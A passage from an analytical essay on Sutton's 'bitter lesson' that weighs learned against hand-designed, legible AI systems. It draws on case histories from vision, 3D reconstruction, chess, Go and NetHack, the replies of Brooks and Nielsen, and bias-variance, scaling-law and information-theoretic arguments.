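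Hand-designed parts lasted a little longer in object detection, where a program must also draw a box around each object. The 2013 winner, from the University of Amsterdam, used hand-designed colour features and then adjusted its scores with a convolutional network. Its average precision was 22.6 per cent, compared with 19.4 per cent for a New York University entry that used a convolutional network throughout and had outside training data. A year later almost every team used convolutional networks, and the best detection score nearly doubled.

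Classification error kept falling as networks grew deeper. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists winning error rates of 6.7 per cent in 2014, 3.57 per cent in 2015 and 2.25 per cent in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification contest. A trained person's error rate on the same task is about 5 per cent.

### Vision transformers

AlexNet and its successors still relied on two assumptions that people had built in through convolution. One, called locality, is that nearby pixels should be analysed together first. The other is that a filter that is useful in one part of an image will be useful everywhere else.

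Vision transformers drop most of this. Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced them in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). Their network cuts a 224 × 224 pixel picture into 196 squares, each 16 pixels wide. It turns each square into a list of numbers, adds a learned marker for the square's position, and processes the squares as a language model processes words. Any square can influence any other from the first layer, so the network has to learn from examples that neighbouring squares tend to be related.

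How well vision transformers perform against convolutional networks depends on the amount of training data. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) recounts that transformers trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images scored a few points below convolutional networks of the same size. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained them on 14 million or 300 million images, the transformers matched or beat the best results on several tests. The researchers concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", meaning the assumptions built into a network's design.

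This is the crossover that Sutton describes, but part of the transformers' lead comes from hardware. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021, since updated) notes that recent chips favour transformers over convolutional networks, and the performance gap between the two architectures is smaller in comparisons that hold computation equal. Convolution also never produced intermediate results that people could read, so its decline is evidence only about hand-designed structure.

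### Learning without labels

Researchers next removed the need for human labels. In self-supervised learning, a network trains on a task derived from the images themselves. Meta's DINOv3, released in August 2025, has 7 billion parameters and learned from about 1.7 billion unlabelled images. Two copies of the network receive different crops of the same photograph, and the "student" copy learns to predict the "teacher" copy's output. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's, so the target improves as training proceeds. The student also has to fill in hidden squares of the image.

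In Meta's tests, DINOv3 matched or beat specialised systems at tasks such as outlining objects, even though Meta kept the model's own parameters frozen and trained only a small added part for each task. It named the main object in a picture almost as accurately as the best networks trained on captioned images.

People still supply some knowledge of images, but through the training task. Training the network to give the same output for two crops of a picture, or for a picture and a recoloured copy, teaches it that framing and colour shifts rarely change what a picture shows. Meta's researchers also selected the training images from a much larger pool. Neither choice puts rules about particular objects into the network itself.

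### Three-dimensional reconstruction

Reconstructing a scene from photographs seemed a safer place for explicit human knowledge, because the geometry of cameras is exact and well understood. The classic method, structure from motion, finds distinctive points with SIFT or a similar feature and matches them between photographs. It discards matches that no pair of camera positions could produce, then calculates the positions of the cameras and points. A final step, bundle adjustment, shifts all of these together to minimise

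$$\sum_{i,j} \left\lVert x_{ij} - \pi(C_i, X_j) \right\rVert^2,$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the place where point $j$ appears in photograph $i$, and $\pi(C_i, X_j)$ is the place where it should appear given camera $C_i$ and point position $X_j$.

In March 2025, Jianyuan Wang and colleagues at Oxford and Meta released VGGT, a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters that replaces most of these steps. It takes between one and a few hundred photographs and outputs the camera positions, the distance to every pixel and a set of three-dimensional points in a single pass. VGGT scored 85.3 out of 100 for camera accuracy on ten-image samples from house-tour videos it had not trained on, taking about 0.2 seconds. A structure-from-motion pipeline with learned point matching scored 45.2 and took about 15 seconds.

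Explicit geometry still helped. When Wang and colleagues followed the network with bundle adjustment, a step from the older structure-from-motion method, the score rose to 93.5 and the time to 1.8 seconds. Structure-from-motion programs also produced much of VGGT's training data by calculating the camera positions that the network learned to predict.

VGGT can predict three-dimensional points directly, or a short formula can calculate them from its predicted distances and camera positions, both of which a person can check. Calculating the points was more accurate. Depth Anything 3, which ByteDance released in November 2025, kept the distances and replaced the camera output with a direction for each pixel. It reports better accuracy than VGGT with a plainer transformer, so simplifying the network did not require giving up outputs with a clear physical meaning.

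### Deep Blue

Chess is Sutton's first example. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. Sutton attributes the win to "massive, deep search" and recalls that researchers who had tried to build an understanding of chess into their programs were dismayed. They complained that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played.

Deep Blue searched between 100 million and 200 million positions a second on 480 custom chips. A chess program of this kind looks several moves ahead, assumes that each side will choose its best move, and scores the positions where it stops. Alpha–beta search saves work by skipping any line of play that one side would never allow because it already has a better option.

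The score came from a weighted sum of features:

$$V(s) = \sum_i w_i f_i(s).$$

Each feature $f_i$ measures something about the position $s$, such as a rook on an open file or an exposed king, and $w_i$ is its weight. Deep Blue's designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, wrote in 2002 that the program had about 8,000 such features and that people had created or tuned the great majority by hand. Grandmasters also prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions.

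Deep Blue combined massive search with a large body of chess knowledge, whether or not anyone could have read its 8,000-term sum as an explanation. The program's history doesn't show how much each contributed. Kasparov won the first match 4–2 in February 1996, and before the rematch IBM both more than doubled the number of chips and raised the number of features from about 6,400 to over 8,000. Deep Blue's victory in the rematch shows that search at this scale could beat a world champion when experts supplied the evaluation, which is a weaker claim than the lesson Sutton draws from it.

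### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Go was much harder for this approach. A typical position has around 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody had written a good evaluation function. Google DeepMind solved the problem with learned evaluation and then removed human input from its programs one piece at a time.

| System | Human input removed | Human input that remained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
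| AlphaGo (2016) | Hand-written evaluation | Expert games, handcrafted features, rules | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 and Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Expert games, handcrafted features | Rules, symmetry of the board | Beat the version that played Lee 100–0, and a later version 89–11 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Board symmetry, most tuning for a single game | Rules | Beat Stockfish at chess with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws; won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |
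| MuZero (2019) | Rules during search | Legal moves in the actual position, results of games | Level with AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly stronger at Go |

MuZero's row gives ratings instead of a match score because DeepMind compared the programs by rating. MuZero also set a record average score on 57 Atari video games without being given a simulator to search with.

All four use a network to guide a tree search. The network looks at a position and estimates both who is winning and how promising each move is. From position $s$, the search explores the move $a$ with the highest value of

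$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average result found so far after the move, $P$ is the network's initial estimate of how promising the move is, $N(s)$ and $N(s,a)$ count how often the search has visited the position and tried the move, respectively, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours moves that have a high initial estimate but that the search has rarely tried.

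AlphaGo's network first learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions in games between strong players. AlphaGo Zero started with random play. At each turn it ran a search, which usually found a better move than the network alone, and then trained the network to predict the search's choices and the winner. A better network makes the next search better, so the process can keep using more computation without human games.

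The 100–0 score overstates how much training on human games held the program back, since DeepMind also changed the network's design. In a closer comparison in the same paper, the team trained one network of the new design on human games and another through self-play. The network trained on human games was stronger at first and always better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught one became the stronger player within 24 hours. This is among the clearest historical support for Sutton, and the human input it tested was example data rather than rules or a readable format.

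A larger search doesn't always win at chess. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, and spent far more computation on judging each one.

MuZero's search is less legible than AlphaGo's. One learned function converts the current position into a list of numbers, and a second predicts how that list changes after each move. A person can still follow the sequence of moves, but the predicted positions no longer exist as boards. DeepMind gave up that readability without gaining strength in chess and shogi, but the new method also works where nobody can write down the rules.

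### Stockfish

The development of Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have worked on since 2008, is a better test than the match it lost to AlphaZero. Its developers replaced one part and left the rest alone, and they measured almost every change over tens of thousands of games.

Until 2020 Stockfish had the same broad design as Deep Blue, with alpha–beta search and a hand-written evaluation. That August the developers added a small neural evaluator called NNUE, which Yu Nasu had invented for shogi in 2018. Its inputs record which piece stands on which square, relative to the position of each king. The first layer adds up one list of numbers $W$ for each piece, and since most moves change the place of a single piece, the program can update the total $h$ instead of calculating it afresh:

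$$h' = h - W_{\text{old square}} + W_{\text{new square}}.$$

This makes the network fast enough to judge millions of positions a second on an ordinary processor.

In the developers' test of 60,000 fast games, the new version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. That is a gain of about 93 points on the Elo scale, where a player who is $d$ points stronger has an expected score of

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

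A difference of 93 points gives an expected score of 63 per cent. In a second test, at a slower pace and with eight processor threads, the gain was 89 points. Both versions otherwise used the same search, so the improvement came from replacing hand-written chess knowledge with a learned evaluation. But the hand-written evaluation had helped to train the first networks, which learned to predict scores from Stockfish's searches.

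For three years Stockfish kept its old hand-written evaluation for lopsided positions, where speed mattered more than precision. The developers deleted it in July 2023, with little effect on playing strength, and later added a second, smaller network to evaluate those positions. Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first version without any hand-written evaluation. Its developers measured a gain of up to 27 Elo points over the previous release, from all the changes combined.

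Stockfish's search is still largely hand-written. It contains many rules for saving effort. Under null-move pruning, for example, the program stops examining a line if a side would still be winning comfortably after giving its opponent a free move. People propose these rules, then use thousands of games played on volunteers' computers to choose which ones to keep and to tune their settings. Some chess knowledge has also returned to the evaluator. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, has inputs for which pieces attack which others, information that earlier networks had to work out from the positions alone.

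Stockfish's main rival, Leela Chess Zero, is an open-source project based on AlphaZero. It uses a much larger network and a more general search than Stockfish. Leela beat Stockfish in two finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship, 53.5–46.5 in 2019 and 52.5–47.5 in early 2020. Stockfish won the next final, in mid-2020, 53.5–46.5 while its evaluation was still hand-written. It won the following final 54.5–45.5 with NNUE and kept the title through 2025, beating Leela in most of the finals.

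The two programs run on different kinds of processor, so these matches can't show which method makes better use of equal computation. Still, a small learned evaluator inside a specialised, hand-written search has stayed ahead of the more general design for about five years. So far, Sutton's pattern fits the history of Stockfish's evaluation but not that of its search.

### NetHack

NetHack is the main counterexample in games. It is a text-based game from 1987 in which a character explores a randomly generated dungeon of about 50 levels, retrieves an amulet and returns to the surface. A winning game can take more than 100,000 steps, and death means starting again in a new dungeon.

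In 2021 the NetHack Challenge invited teams to enter either trained agents or hand-written "symbolic" bots. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that the three best entries were all symbolic. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural category. That neural entry was a hybrid, with a trained network for fighting and hand-written rules for exploring, eating and managing equipment.

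AutoAscend keeps a detailed record of the dungeon and chooses among strategies that can interrupt one another. Combat interrupts exploration when a monster appears, and emergency healing interrupts combat. In a fight, the bot scores 34 possible actions and takes the best. When hungry, it eats fresh corpses if they are safe, then stored rations. As a last resort it prays, but never twice within 500 turns.

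Hambro and colleagues attribute the symbolic bots' success partly to such strategies, which drew on "rich, human-legible representations of the game state". Trained agents struggled to discover similar long-term plans from rare rewards. The winning bots had both hand-designed structure and readable representations, so the contest can't separate the effects of the two any better than most of the historical defeats can.

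The victory was also limited, since no entry came close to winning the game and 5,300 is only just above a beginner's score. Some bots protected weak characters by staying on the upper levels, where many of the characters starved. The trained agents used little computation by the standards of AlphaZero, and one of the two baselines provided to competitors needed less than a day on a single graphics card.

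A defender of the bitter lesson could therefore reply that learning had not yet had a fair chance. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) tested part of that reply. The researchers recorded AutoAscend's games, including which strategy it was using at each moment, and trained networks to imitate it. Their best agent improved on the median score of earlier fully neural agents by 127 per cent when it learned only from recordings, and by 25 per cent when it could also practise in the game. It still scored below the best symbolic bots, and they concluded that scaling alone was not enough to close the gap. In November 2024, *BALROG*, a set of games for testing language models, still listed a hand-coded bot as the strongest NetHack player.

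Hand-written bots have not mastered NetHack either. BotHack once won, but mostly through an exploit that the game's developers have since removed, according to *LuckyMera* (2023).

By September 2026 language models had not solved NetHack, and they still played much better with hand-written help. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, compared 14 models with and without a library of 78 skills, which are short programs for tasks such as exploring a level or fighting a monster. They measured progress on a scale from 0 to 100 based on the deepest dungeon level and highest experience level reached. The models averaged 0.69 when they chose individual keystrokes and 1.98 when they chose skills. Skills also cut the average cost of a game from $4.35 to $0.59. GPT-5, the strongest model in the comparison, reached the fourth dungeon level in 84 per cent of games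 with skills and 3 per cent without them.

Two further results bear on whether such structure limits the gain from computation, and both count against premise 3. Among Meta's Llama models, skills multiplied the depth reached by 1.7 for a 3-billion-parameter model and by 3.0 for one with 70 billion. When Cupiał and colleagues trained two small models through reinforcement learning, the versions with skills widened their lead. However, the models without skills barely left the first level at any size, so the larger multiple mostly means that bigger models use the skills better. The training runs were also short, at 264 updates. Neither result rules out that models without skills could overtake those with them once models can handle single keystrokes well.

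The best trained model in that work averaged a score of about 1,016, well below AutoAscend's median of 5,300, although the two used different versions of the task. Models that could use both skills and keystrokes progressed 95 per cent as far on average as those limited to skills, but they could still act when the library lacked a skill they needed. In one game, GPT-5 was trapped in a vault and the guard demanded that it drop its gold. The library had no skill for this, so GPT-5 dropped the gold with individual keystrokes and then went back to using skills.

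A third possibility is for a general learned system to write the symbolic bot. In *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026), coding agents received a game's description and an empty file, experimented with the game, and wrote a program that then played without further help from the model. One game was an unpublished dungeon game in the same genre as NetHack. Programs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 cleared 39.0 per cent of the test dungeons, those by its later Claude Fable 5 84.8 per cent, and those by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 97.9 per cent. When models had to write a program in one attempt without trying the game, even the best averaged no more than 27 per cent.

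These programs blur the contrast that the 2021 contest set up. Like AutoAscend's, their strategies are explicit code that a programmer can inspect. But a model produced them through trial and error, the kind of general method that Sutton recommends, and newer models produced better ones. Huang and Xiao did not test NetHack or measure how easily people could understand the programs.

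## Whether the systems that lost were legible

Most of the contests between AI systems in speech, translation, vision and games were between engineered systems and learned ones. In the argument against legible design, these count as contests between systems that people could read and systems that they couldn't. That is a different comparison, because a hand-built system can be unreadable and a learned one can produce intermediate results that anyone can follow.

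Here are rough scores for nine of the systems. A high score for readable representation means a person could see from the intermediate results why the system produced a particular output.

| System | Hand-designed structure | Readable representation | Modular decomposition | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay-II | High | High | High | Separate expert programs wrote guesses about words on a shared blackboard |
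| Harpy | High | High | Low | A compiler merged hand-written rules into one network, where each path is a sentence |
| Hidden Markov recogniser | Medium | Medium | High | People chose the phonemes, but the sound statistics came from data |
| Phrase-based translator | Low | High | High | The phrase pairs came from data, and a person could list those behind any translation |
| SIFT pipeline | High | Low | High | People designed the edge counts, but the resulting numbers name nothing in the picture |
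| Deep Blue | High | Medium | High | Each term had a chess meaning, but thousands of terms fed one score |
| Stockfish before 2020 | High | High | High | Named chess concepts made up the score |
| AlphaZero | Low | Medium | Medium | The search ran through real board positions, but a network judged them |
| Language-model translator, answering directly | Low | Low | Low | One network turns text into text with no fixed steps between |

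Newer systems mostly have less hand-designed structure, but readability doesn't consistently decline with it. The SIFT pipeline that lost to AlexNet was never readable, while the phrase-based translator was readable even though it learned its phrases from data.

### How much a person could read

A system made of readable pieces can still be too big to follow. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, describe one piece of their program's evaluation in full, the value of a rook on a file (a column of the board). For each file, the chip looked up five facts: whether an enemy pawn stood there, which of four kinds of obstacle the rook faced, whether a friendly pawn stood there, how many rooks (none, one or two) were clear of their own pawns, and how central the file was on a four-step scale. That gives

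$$2 \times 4 \times 2 \times 3 \times 4 = 192$$

combinations, with one table for each colour. Each entry held a basic value and two settings for how much the rook endangered the enemy king. There was also an exception for a pawn in a position to capture another pawn, which only half blocked the rook. The designers considered this exception critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

A chess player could follow all of this. But the two rook tables accounted for only 384 of the evaluation's 8,150 adjustable settings. The designers couldn't set that many one by one, so they wrote a program that set related values together. They could also understand what a term meant and still misjudge how much it should count. An automatic tuning tool showed that they had set the weights for pawns sheltering the king systematically too low.

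Explaining a move was harder still. Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the match, so a three-minute search covered more than 20 billion positions. A person could read the line of play the program predicted, but could not check all the lines it had rejected. The search could also run differently when repeated on the same position, which made faults harder to find.

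TechTalks' *The real “Bitter Lesson” of artificial intelligence* criticizes the lesson for leaving little or no room for transparency. It says hand-written parts are useful because a programmer can use them to fix a specific fault, whereas retraining a network isn't guaranteed to fix it. The article adds that such parts stop scaling once they exceed what a few programmers can hold in their heads. Deep Blue's evaluation function was probably close to that limit.

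Size matters less to legibility when only a few entries produce each output. Harpy's network had 15,000 nodes, but each transcript came from a single path through them. Phrase tables for translation were far bigger. A pair of 20-word sentences that match word for word in the same order yields 57 phrase pairs of up to three words (20 + 19 + 18), so 1.7 million such pairs would yield about 97 million, many of them repeats. Nobody could read the whole table, but one translation might use only eight entries, and an engineer could list them and find the wrong one.

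Markov-model recognisers were readable only down to the phoneme. A system from the 1990s might have had 5,000 states, 16 bell curves for each state and 39 numbers for each slice of sound. The curves alone would need about 6.2 million means and variances. An engineer could see that the program had heard a "t", but these numbers would not usefully explain why.

Stockfish's old evaluation is the clearest case of a readable part losing. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes it as a function of chess concepts, and the program could print a position's score under about a dozen headings, such as mobility and king safety. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023), a user called amchess wrote that many grandmasters found it useful to compare the old evaluation with the network's, because the differences revealed interesting patterns. They lost that comparison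 when the developers deleted the old evaluation. But the old evaluation was hand-written as well as readable, so its defeat doesn't show how a learned evaluation with readable headings would have done.

### What the history tests

The historical evidence is strongest for hand-designed structure. Stockfish's developers replaced its evaluator and kept its search, and Koehn and colleagues added a grammatical restriction to a translation system and measured how much it hurt translation quality. The evidence on modular decomposition is weaker. Single networks replaced the pipelines in speech and translation, usually alongside other changes, but the best chess programs still keep search and evaluation separate.

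These comparisons barely test readable representation. In the well-controlled Switchboard experiment, a neural network replaced a mixture of bell curves, and neither was readable. Hearsay-II lost to Harpy, but both were readable and their answers were equally easy to trace, so that comparison doesn't test it either. A log of Hearsay-II's work on one sentence shows it rating "Reddy" at 85 and "any" at 65 as the word after "are", then settling on "any" because the rest of the sentence fitted. Reddy also noted that engineers could remove one of Hearsay-II's knowledge sources to test how much it contributed.

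The phrase-based translator comes closest to a real test, since it had a readable representation and little hand-written linguistic knowledge. It lost partly because of its readable format. A phrase table stores "the big house" and "the large house" as unrelated entries, so evidence about one doesn't improve the translation of the other. A neural network represents similar words by similar lists of numbers, so it can apply what it learns about one word to the other. That is some evidence against readable representations, or at least against tables of fixed word sequences. But Google's neural system also replaced several separately built parts with one network, and nobody measured how much of the gain came from each change.

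### Brooks on where the human work went

Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that designers still supply human ingenuity but now put it into the network's architecture, training procedure, data and labels. He called leaving that work out of the account "sleight of hand". In one of his examples, a network for self-driving cars had read a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit. People know that stop signs are red, but the network would have had to learn how colours in the world relate to pixels in a camera, and it had not learned this from tens of millions of pictures. If someone builds a data set that teaches the network this relation, Brooks counts that as building the knowledge in. He wants to compare methods by all the resources they use, including human effort and electricity.

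Brooks predicted that learning what convolution supplies would take many times more computation, but a year later vision transformers learned much of it from examples. His broader point, that human choices can survive in systems that scale, still holds, since people choose the images and the training task even for networks that learn without labels. However, moving human knowledge into the data does little to make a system legible. Nobody can tell from a vast collection of photographs why a network called one of them a dog. Brooks's reply therefore weakens premise 3 of the argument against legible design but gives little support to legible systems.

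Brooks (2025), in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, applied the argument to robots. The companies Figure and Tesla plan to train humanoid robots on videos of people using their hands, in the hope that end-to-end learning will work as it did for speech, images and language. Brooks replies that those successes all relied on an engineered front end, a fixed first stage that prepares the data:

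- Speech recognisers use frequency bands, which draw on telephone engineers' work on what a listener needs to hear.
- Image networks arrange the camera's stream of pixels into a grid and apply convolution, which Kunihiko Fukushima based on cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys.
- Language models receive tokens, which follow the way people write.

Touch has no such front end, because people have never developed a way to record it and play it back. Brooks cites an estimate of 17,000 touch receptors in the skin of the hand. He also describes an experiment in which a person took seven seconds to pick up a match and light it, and about four times as long with numbed fingertips.

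The three existing front ends look less essential than Brooks suggests. Vision transformers dropped convolution, H-Net did without a token list, and some speech recognisers learn from raw sound, although those recognisers still trail in English. Models such as GPT-3 learn a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, together with everything else, whereas Brooks describes it as the product of a separate early stage of training. The argument about touch is stronger, but it concerns missing data. Sutton could accept it, since no learning method can recover what no sensor recorded.

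Brooks also concedes that getting rid of explicit phoneme models was critical to success in speech, as was getting rid of line-finding, shape and shading in vision. This concession matters more for legibility because those parts produced results with names that people use. The front ends he defends prepare the input and don't explain the output. As in Stockfish, though, the discarded parts were hand-designed as well as legible.

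### Nielsen and the choice of cases

In rough notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen, a physicist and science writer, objects to the word "ultimately" in Sutton's claim that general methods are ultimately the most effective, because it could mean five years or a hundred. He considers Deep Blue a hybrid of search and expert knowledge, and guesses, without claiming evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to it in 1997.

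After Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996, its designers, Campbell and colleagues, decided that the search was good enough and spent most of their time before the rematch on the evaluation, which supports the first of those judgements. Programs with hand-written evaluation remained at or near the top of computer chess until 2020. Someone who needed a readable evaluation in 1997 could have used one for two decades with little or no loss of strength, much longer than the few years allowed for in the argument against legible design.

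Nielsen also questions Sutton's choice of examples. Nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators. A defender can reply that these aren't AI, but Nielsen thinks this defines AI as the problems people handle badly with explicit understanding, which would make the lesson partly true by definition. He offers factoring large whole numbers as a counterexample, because better algorithms have contributed far more to it than faster chips have. He also quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says some problems in particle physics are close to hopeless for deep learning unless researchers build in the symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggests in reply that the lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

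Choosing cases after the results are known makes a pattern look stronger than it is. Suppose engineered parts had lost 40 out of 100 long contests with learned ones. If four of those contests were drawn at random, the engineered parts would have lost all four only about one time in forty, so that result would be impressive. But someone who picks four famous breakthroughs can find four defeats whatever the overall rate.

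Sutton can fairly answer that chess, Go, speech and vision were central problems in AI long before anyone knew which approach would win. That defends his choice of fields but not his choice of parts within them, since Stockfish's hand-written search in chess and the geometry in three-dimensional reconstruction in vision have not lost.

### Data, hardware and money

Even a fair sample of contests would leave it unclear why the losing systems lost. Reddy estimated in the 1970s that the designer of a speech system faced 10 to 15 decisions with 3 to 10 options each, giving between a million and a hundred million possible systems. He thought nobody could evaluate a single choice outside a complete system, because the choices interact.

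In later contests, the competing systems also had different resources. Deep Speech 2 had about twelve times as much training speech as the pipeline it narrowly beat, and AlphaZero and Stockfish ran on different kinds of processor. Once neural networks began to win, they drew more engineers and investment, and chip makers designed hardware for them, as Brooks pointed out in 2019. SIFT pipelines attracted nothing comparable, so the later gap between the two approaches partly reflects this difference in investment.

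Computation is a special case because Sutton claims that general methods win by using more of it, so a comparison that holds it equal would remove the effect he describes. In most of these cases, nobody tested the more relevant question of whether the engineered system could also have made good use of the extra computation. Still, differences in resources can't explain the whole pattern, because neural networks won on Switchboard with the same training speech and in Stockfish on the same processors.

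### How little structure is left

Sutton's best answer to his critics is that little human-designed structure survives, and the amount keeps shrinking. Game programs relied on less human input at each step from Deep Blue to MuZero, and many speech recognisers keep little more phonetic knowledge than a formula for spacing frequency bands.

Stockfish's developers kept the old evaluation through five releases, partly because they thought it might suggest new inputs for the network or improvements to the search. It never did. In their note on its removal, reproduced in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023), they describe it as probably the best of its class and say it made up roughly a quarter of the program's code. Some hand-designed structure has come back since, but far less than they deleted.

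A requirement that makes a system legible can also be thin, like the written summary in the loan example. Thin structure is the kind that has lasted, so the history gives little reason to think such a requirement would make a system fail. It could still reduce performance, though. The phoneme set had only about forty symbols, and speech recognisers did better without it once training data were plentiful.

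## Theory and scaling experiments on built-in structure

Statistical theory and scaling experiments can isolate a single design choice, which the contests in speech, vision and games rarely did. They bear directly on the claim that human-chosen structure limits how much a system gains from computation, which is premise 3 of the argument against legible design.

### Bias and variance

A trained system makes two kinds of avoidable error. Bias comes from wrong assumptions, and more data does not remove it. Variance comes from the accidents of the training sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. For squared error, averaged over all the training sets the system might have received, the total is

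$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise},$$

where noise is whatever nobody could predict from the input.

A built-in assumption lowers variance because it leaves the system fewer possibilities to choose among. If the assumption is false, it also adds bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a power company wants to predict electricity demand from temperature. It can fit a straight line, which has 2 adjustable numbers, or a flexible curve, which has 20. With one unit of noise, the variance in this kind of fitting is roughly the number of adjustable numbers divided by the number of examples, $n$. If the true relationship bends slightly, so that the line has a squared bias of 0.04, the avoidable errors are

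$$\text{line: } 0.04 + \frac{2}{n}, \qquad \text{curve: } \frac{20}{n}.$$

With 100 examples, the line has the lower error, 0.06 compared with 0.20 for the curve. Their errors are equal at 450 examples, and at 10,000 the curve's error is a twentieth of the line's. But if the relationship really is straight, the line has no bias and its error is lower at every sample size. Having lots of data is therefore a reason to drop only the assumptions that are false.

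The same assumption can be true of some inputs and false of others. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* gives the example of convolution, which assumes that neighbouring pixels are related. That holds for most photographs but not for QR codes, where black turns abruptly to white. Designers can't avoid this problem by assuming nothing. *The Illusion of Replacement* cites the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no learning algorithm can beat all others on every possible task without assumptions about where the data come from.

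### Three ways structure can change a scaling law

The formula given earlier for premise 3 let error fall all the way to zero. A more realistic one adds a floor, the error that would remain with unlimited computation:

$$e(C) = \text{floor} + A\,C^{-a}.$$

As before, $C$ is the computation and $a$ is the scaling exponent, while $A$ is a coefficient. Human-chosen structure could raise the floor, increase $A$ or reduce $a$, with very different consequences. The table uses invented numbers to compare a general system with three structured ones.

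| Computation $C$ | General system: $2+20C^{-0.25}$ | Higher floor: $8+4C^{-0.5}$ | Larger coefficient: $2+22C^{-0.25}$ | Smaller exponent: $2+20C^{-0.20}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 22.0 |
| 100 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 100,000,000 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

The system with the higher error floor has a useful but wrong assumption built in. It starts with an error of 12, compared with 22 for the general system, but no amount of computation can take its error below 8. The general system improves faster and overtakes it near $C = 95$, which is the pattern Sutton describes.

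The system with the larger coefficient has the same exponent as the general system, as in the earlier example, so it needs a fixed multiple of the general system's computation to match it. Here the multiple is $(22/20)^{1/0.25} = 1.1^4 \approx 1.46$.

With the smaller exponent, matching the general system takes $C^{0.25}$ times as much computation, so the disadvantage grows from a factor of 10 at $C = 10{,}000$ to a factor of 100 at $C = 100{,}000{,}000$.

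The argument against legible design holds only if legibility raises the floor or reduces the exponent. If it only enlarges the coefficient, legible systems cost 46 per cent more to train in this example, and a bank that has to justify its decisions might well pay that. Structure can also improve the floor, the exponent or the coefficient.

All four systems have errors between 8.3 and 10 near $C = 100$, so testing only there would show little about which would do best at larger $C$.

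### What a readable bottleneck costs

Information theory gives an exact measure of how much predictive accuracy is lost to one kind of legibility. Suppose a system turns its input $X$ into a readable summary $Z$ and then predicts an outcome $Y$ from $Z$ alone, like the bank that estimates repayment from a written summary of an applicant's transactions. The usual score for such predictions is log loss, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the system gave to what happened. The loss is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and very large for a confident wrong one.

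The best possible average loss from the full input is the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$, and the best possible from the summary is $H(Y \mid Z)$. Since the system computes $Z$ from $X$, anyone who has $X$ gains nothing by also seeing $Z$. The price of the bottleneck is therefore

$$H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y \mid X) = I(Y;X \mid Z),$$

which is the information about the outcome that remains in the input for someone who already has the summary. If $Z$ keeps everything that matters to $Y$, the price is zero, even if $Z$ throws away most of $X$.

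Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group of applicants have identical summaries. Half have a 90 per cent chance of repaying and half have a 70 per cent chance, depending on a detail that the summary omits. A predictor with the full transactions can reach an average loss of 0.675 bits. A predictor with only the summary can do no better than predict 80 per cent for everyone, which gives an average loss of 0.722 bits. The bottleneck therefore adds 0.047 bits of loss per applicant.

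This penalty raises the lowest error the model can reach, so more computation will not remove it, but a better summary will. Its size depends largely on how much the designer fixes in advance. A summary limited to ten items from a list that the credit officers wrote may leave out something important, and nobody can correct the omission without changing the list. If the model learns during training what to put in the summary, and the summary can be as long as necessary, the penalty can fall towards zero.

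Requiring a summary also loses no information if the final stage can see the input as well. A language model that writes out its working can still see the question, so the working can't deprive it of information. But a person who reads the working can no longer be sure that the answer depended on it.

### Supervising the steps

A second body of theory suggests that intermediate steps can make learning easier. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) study a learner that has to discover an unknown rule in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*. The rule reads the text so far and appends one token, and after $T$ repetitions the last token is the answer. For example, to find the last digit of a sum of a thousand numbers, the rule could add one number at each step and write only the last digit of the running total.

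End-to-end supervision trains the learner on questions and final answers, while step supervision also includes every token in between. In both cases, the test scores only the final answer.

The number of examples a learner needs depends on how flexible the class of candidate rules is. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, $d$, which is the largest number of inputs to which the rules can give every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. Joshi and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, an end-to-end learner needs examples in proportion to $d \times T$, where $T$ is the number of steps. With $d = 10$ and $T = 1{,}000$, there is a class of rules for which any such learner that sees fewer than 5,000 examples can get at least a quarter of new questions wrong, with at least 80 per cent probability. With step supervision, the number of examples grows only with $d \log T$.

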